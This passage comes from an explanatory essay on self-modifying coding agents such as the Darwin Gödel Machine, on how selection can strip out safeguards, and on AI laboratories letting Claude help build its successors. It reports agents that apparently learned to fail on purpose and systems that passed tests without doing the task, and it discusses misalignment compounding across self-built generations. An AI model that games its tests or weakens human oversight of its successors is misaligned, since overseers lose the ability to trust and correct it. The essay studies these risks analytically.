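The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 children, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's comparison with its rivals allowed 800 tests. The chance of encountering the change depends on what counts as a trial. If each of the 80 children took 60 tests and the change could occur in any of them, there would be 4,800 trials and a 38% chance of encountering it at least once. But one encounter wouldn't be enough for selection to remove the weakness, because it would harm one program in one test while all the other programs with the same weakness carried on.

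Selection can even remove protection against a rare change, just as it favors robots without cooling units in a cool warehouse. If a safeguard lowers a program's score by 1%, and the accident it prevents would wipe out the whole score in one trial out of 10,000, selection will favor programs without it. The problem is worse because each test starts afresh, so a fatal accident ruins only one test for a program, while a robot would lose everything it could have done afterward.

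Testers can help by causing the change deliberately. If they trigger it in one trial out of 20, there is a 98% chance that it will occur at least once in 80 trials. But they have to think of the change first, and running more trials doesn't help if the tests make it impossible. The isolation that makes these experiments safe also makes many changes impossible. For example, if agents can't reach the computer they run on, selection can't favor those that would treat it with care.

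### Understanding or habit

In Dodgson and colleagues' first Terese version, 18% of the code worked at the first attempt. By version 13 none of it did, even though the share that eventually ran had risen from 26% to 88%. The researchers think the models had learned to fail on purpose, because error messages contain useful information. But the training gave equal credit to every step of a successful run, including any failed first attempts. Later versions may therefore simply have copied the failures along with the fixes, which would produce the same test results.

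A system can also pass its tests without doing what they were meant to measure. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

Other results suggest that the agents gained more than habits that fit one test. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent a different language model, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0% with the same model. The hyperagents' memory and records also helped with a task their lineage had never attempted.

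But none of these programs had to predict how an unfamiliar change would affect it. The researchers chose and installed the new language model, then restarted the agent. To show that it understood its own embeddedness, an agent would have to predict whether it could still use its tools with the new model, and act on that prediction. Researchers could test this by offering the agent a kind of change that none of its ancestors had encountered, such as deleting its notes, and letting it accept or refuse before any of its children had tried it. An agent with only inherited habits would have no good basis for choosing.

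If an agent did choose well, selection might not be the reason. Its language model learned about software from human writing, and may have learned there that a program with a broken editing tool can't repair itself. Selection in these systems changed only the code around that model.

### Who chooses the next model at an AI laboratory

AI laboratories divide the work in a similar way. Language models do much of the building, while people decide what to aim for and what to keep. In a June 2026 article, Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. People still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic also says "We are not there yet" about AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help.

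Claude now also does part of the selection. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the code before they are merged, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. Human review has become a bottleneck, which gives the company a reason to hand more of it to Claude.

Anthropic's clearest example of AI doing research resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine. Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

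These are a company's figures about its own product. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which asked coding agents to build other agents, reports more modest results. Only 5 of 39 combinations of agent and task beat the average of the human-built design, and four of those five used leading commercial models.

Jack Clark of Anthropic expects people's role to shrink further. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that he thinks AI systems could soon be able to design and train better successors without human involvement, so each version of Claude could produce the next. Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models could then compound from one generation to the next while people understood them less and less. The models of repeated self-modification suggest that whether misalignment compounds depends on the kind of error.

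These successors also come about differently from the ones in the experiments. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine writes its child's program, and anyone can read what it changed. People and earlier models write the code that trains a new Claude, rather than writing the model line by line, and the training determines the rest. A builder could understand its own embeddedness very well, write a bug-free training program, and still produce a model that lacks this understanding because the training didn't require it. Reading the training code would not reveal the gap, so someone would have to test the finished model on the kinds of change that matter.
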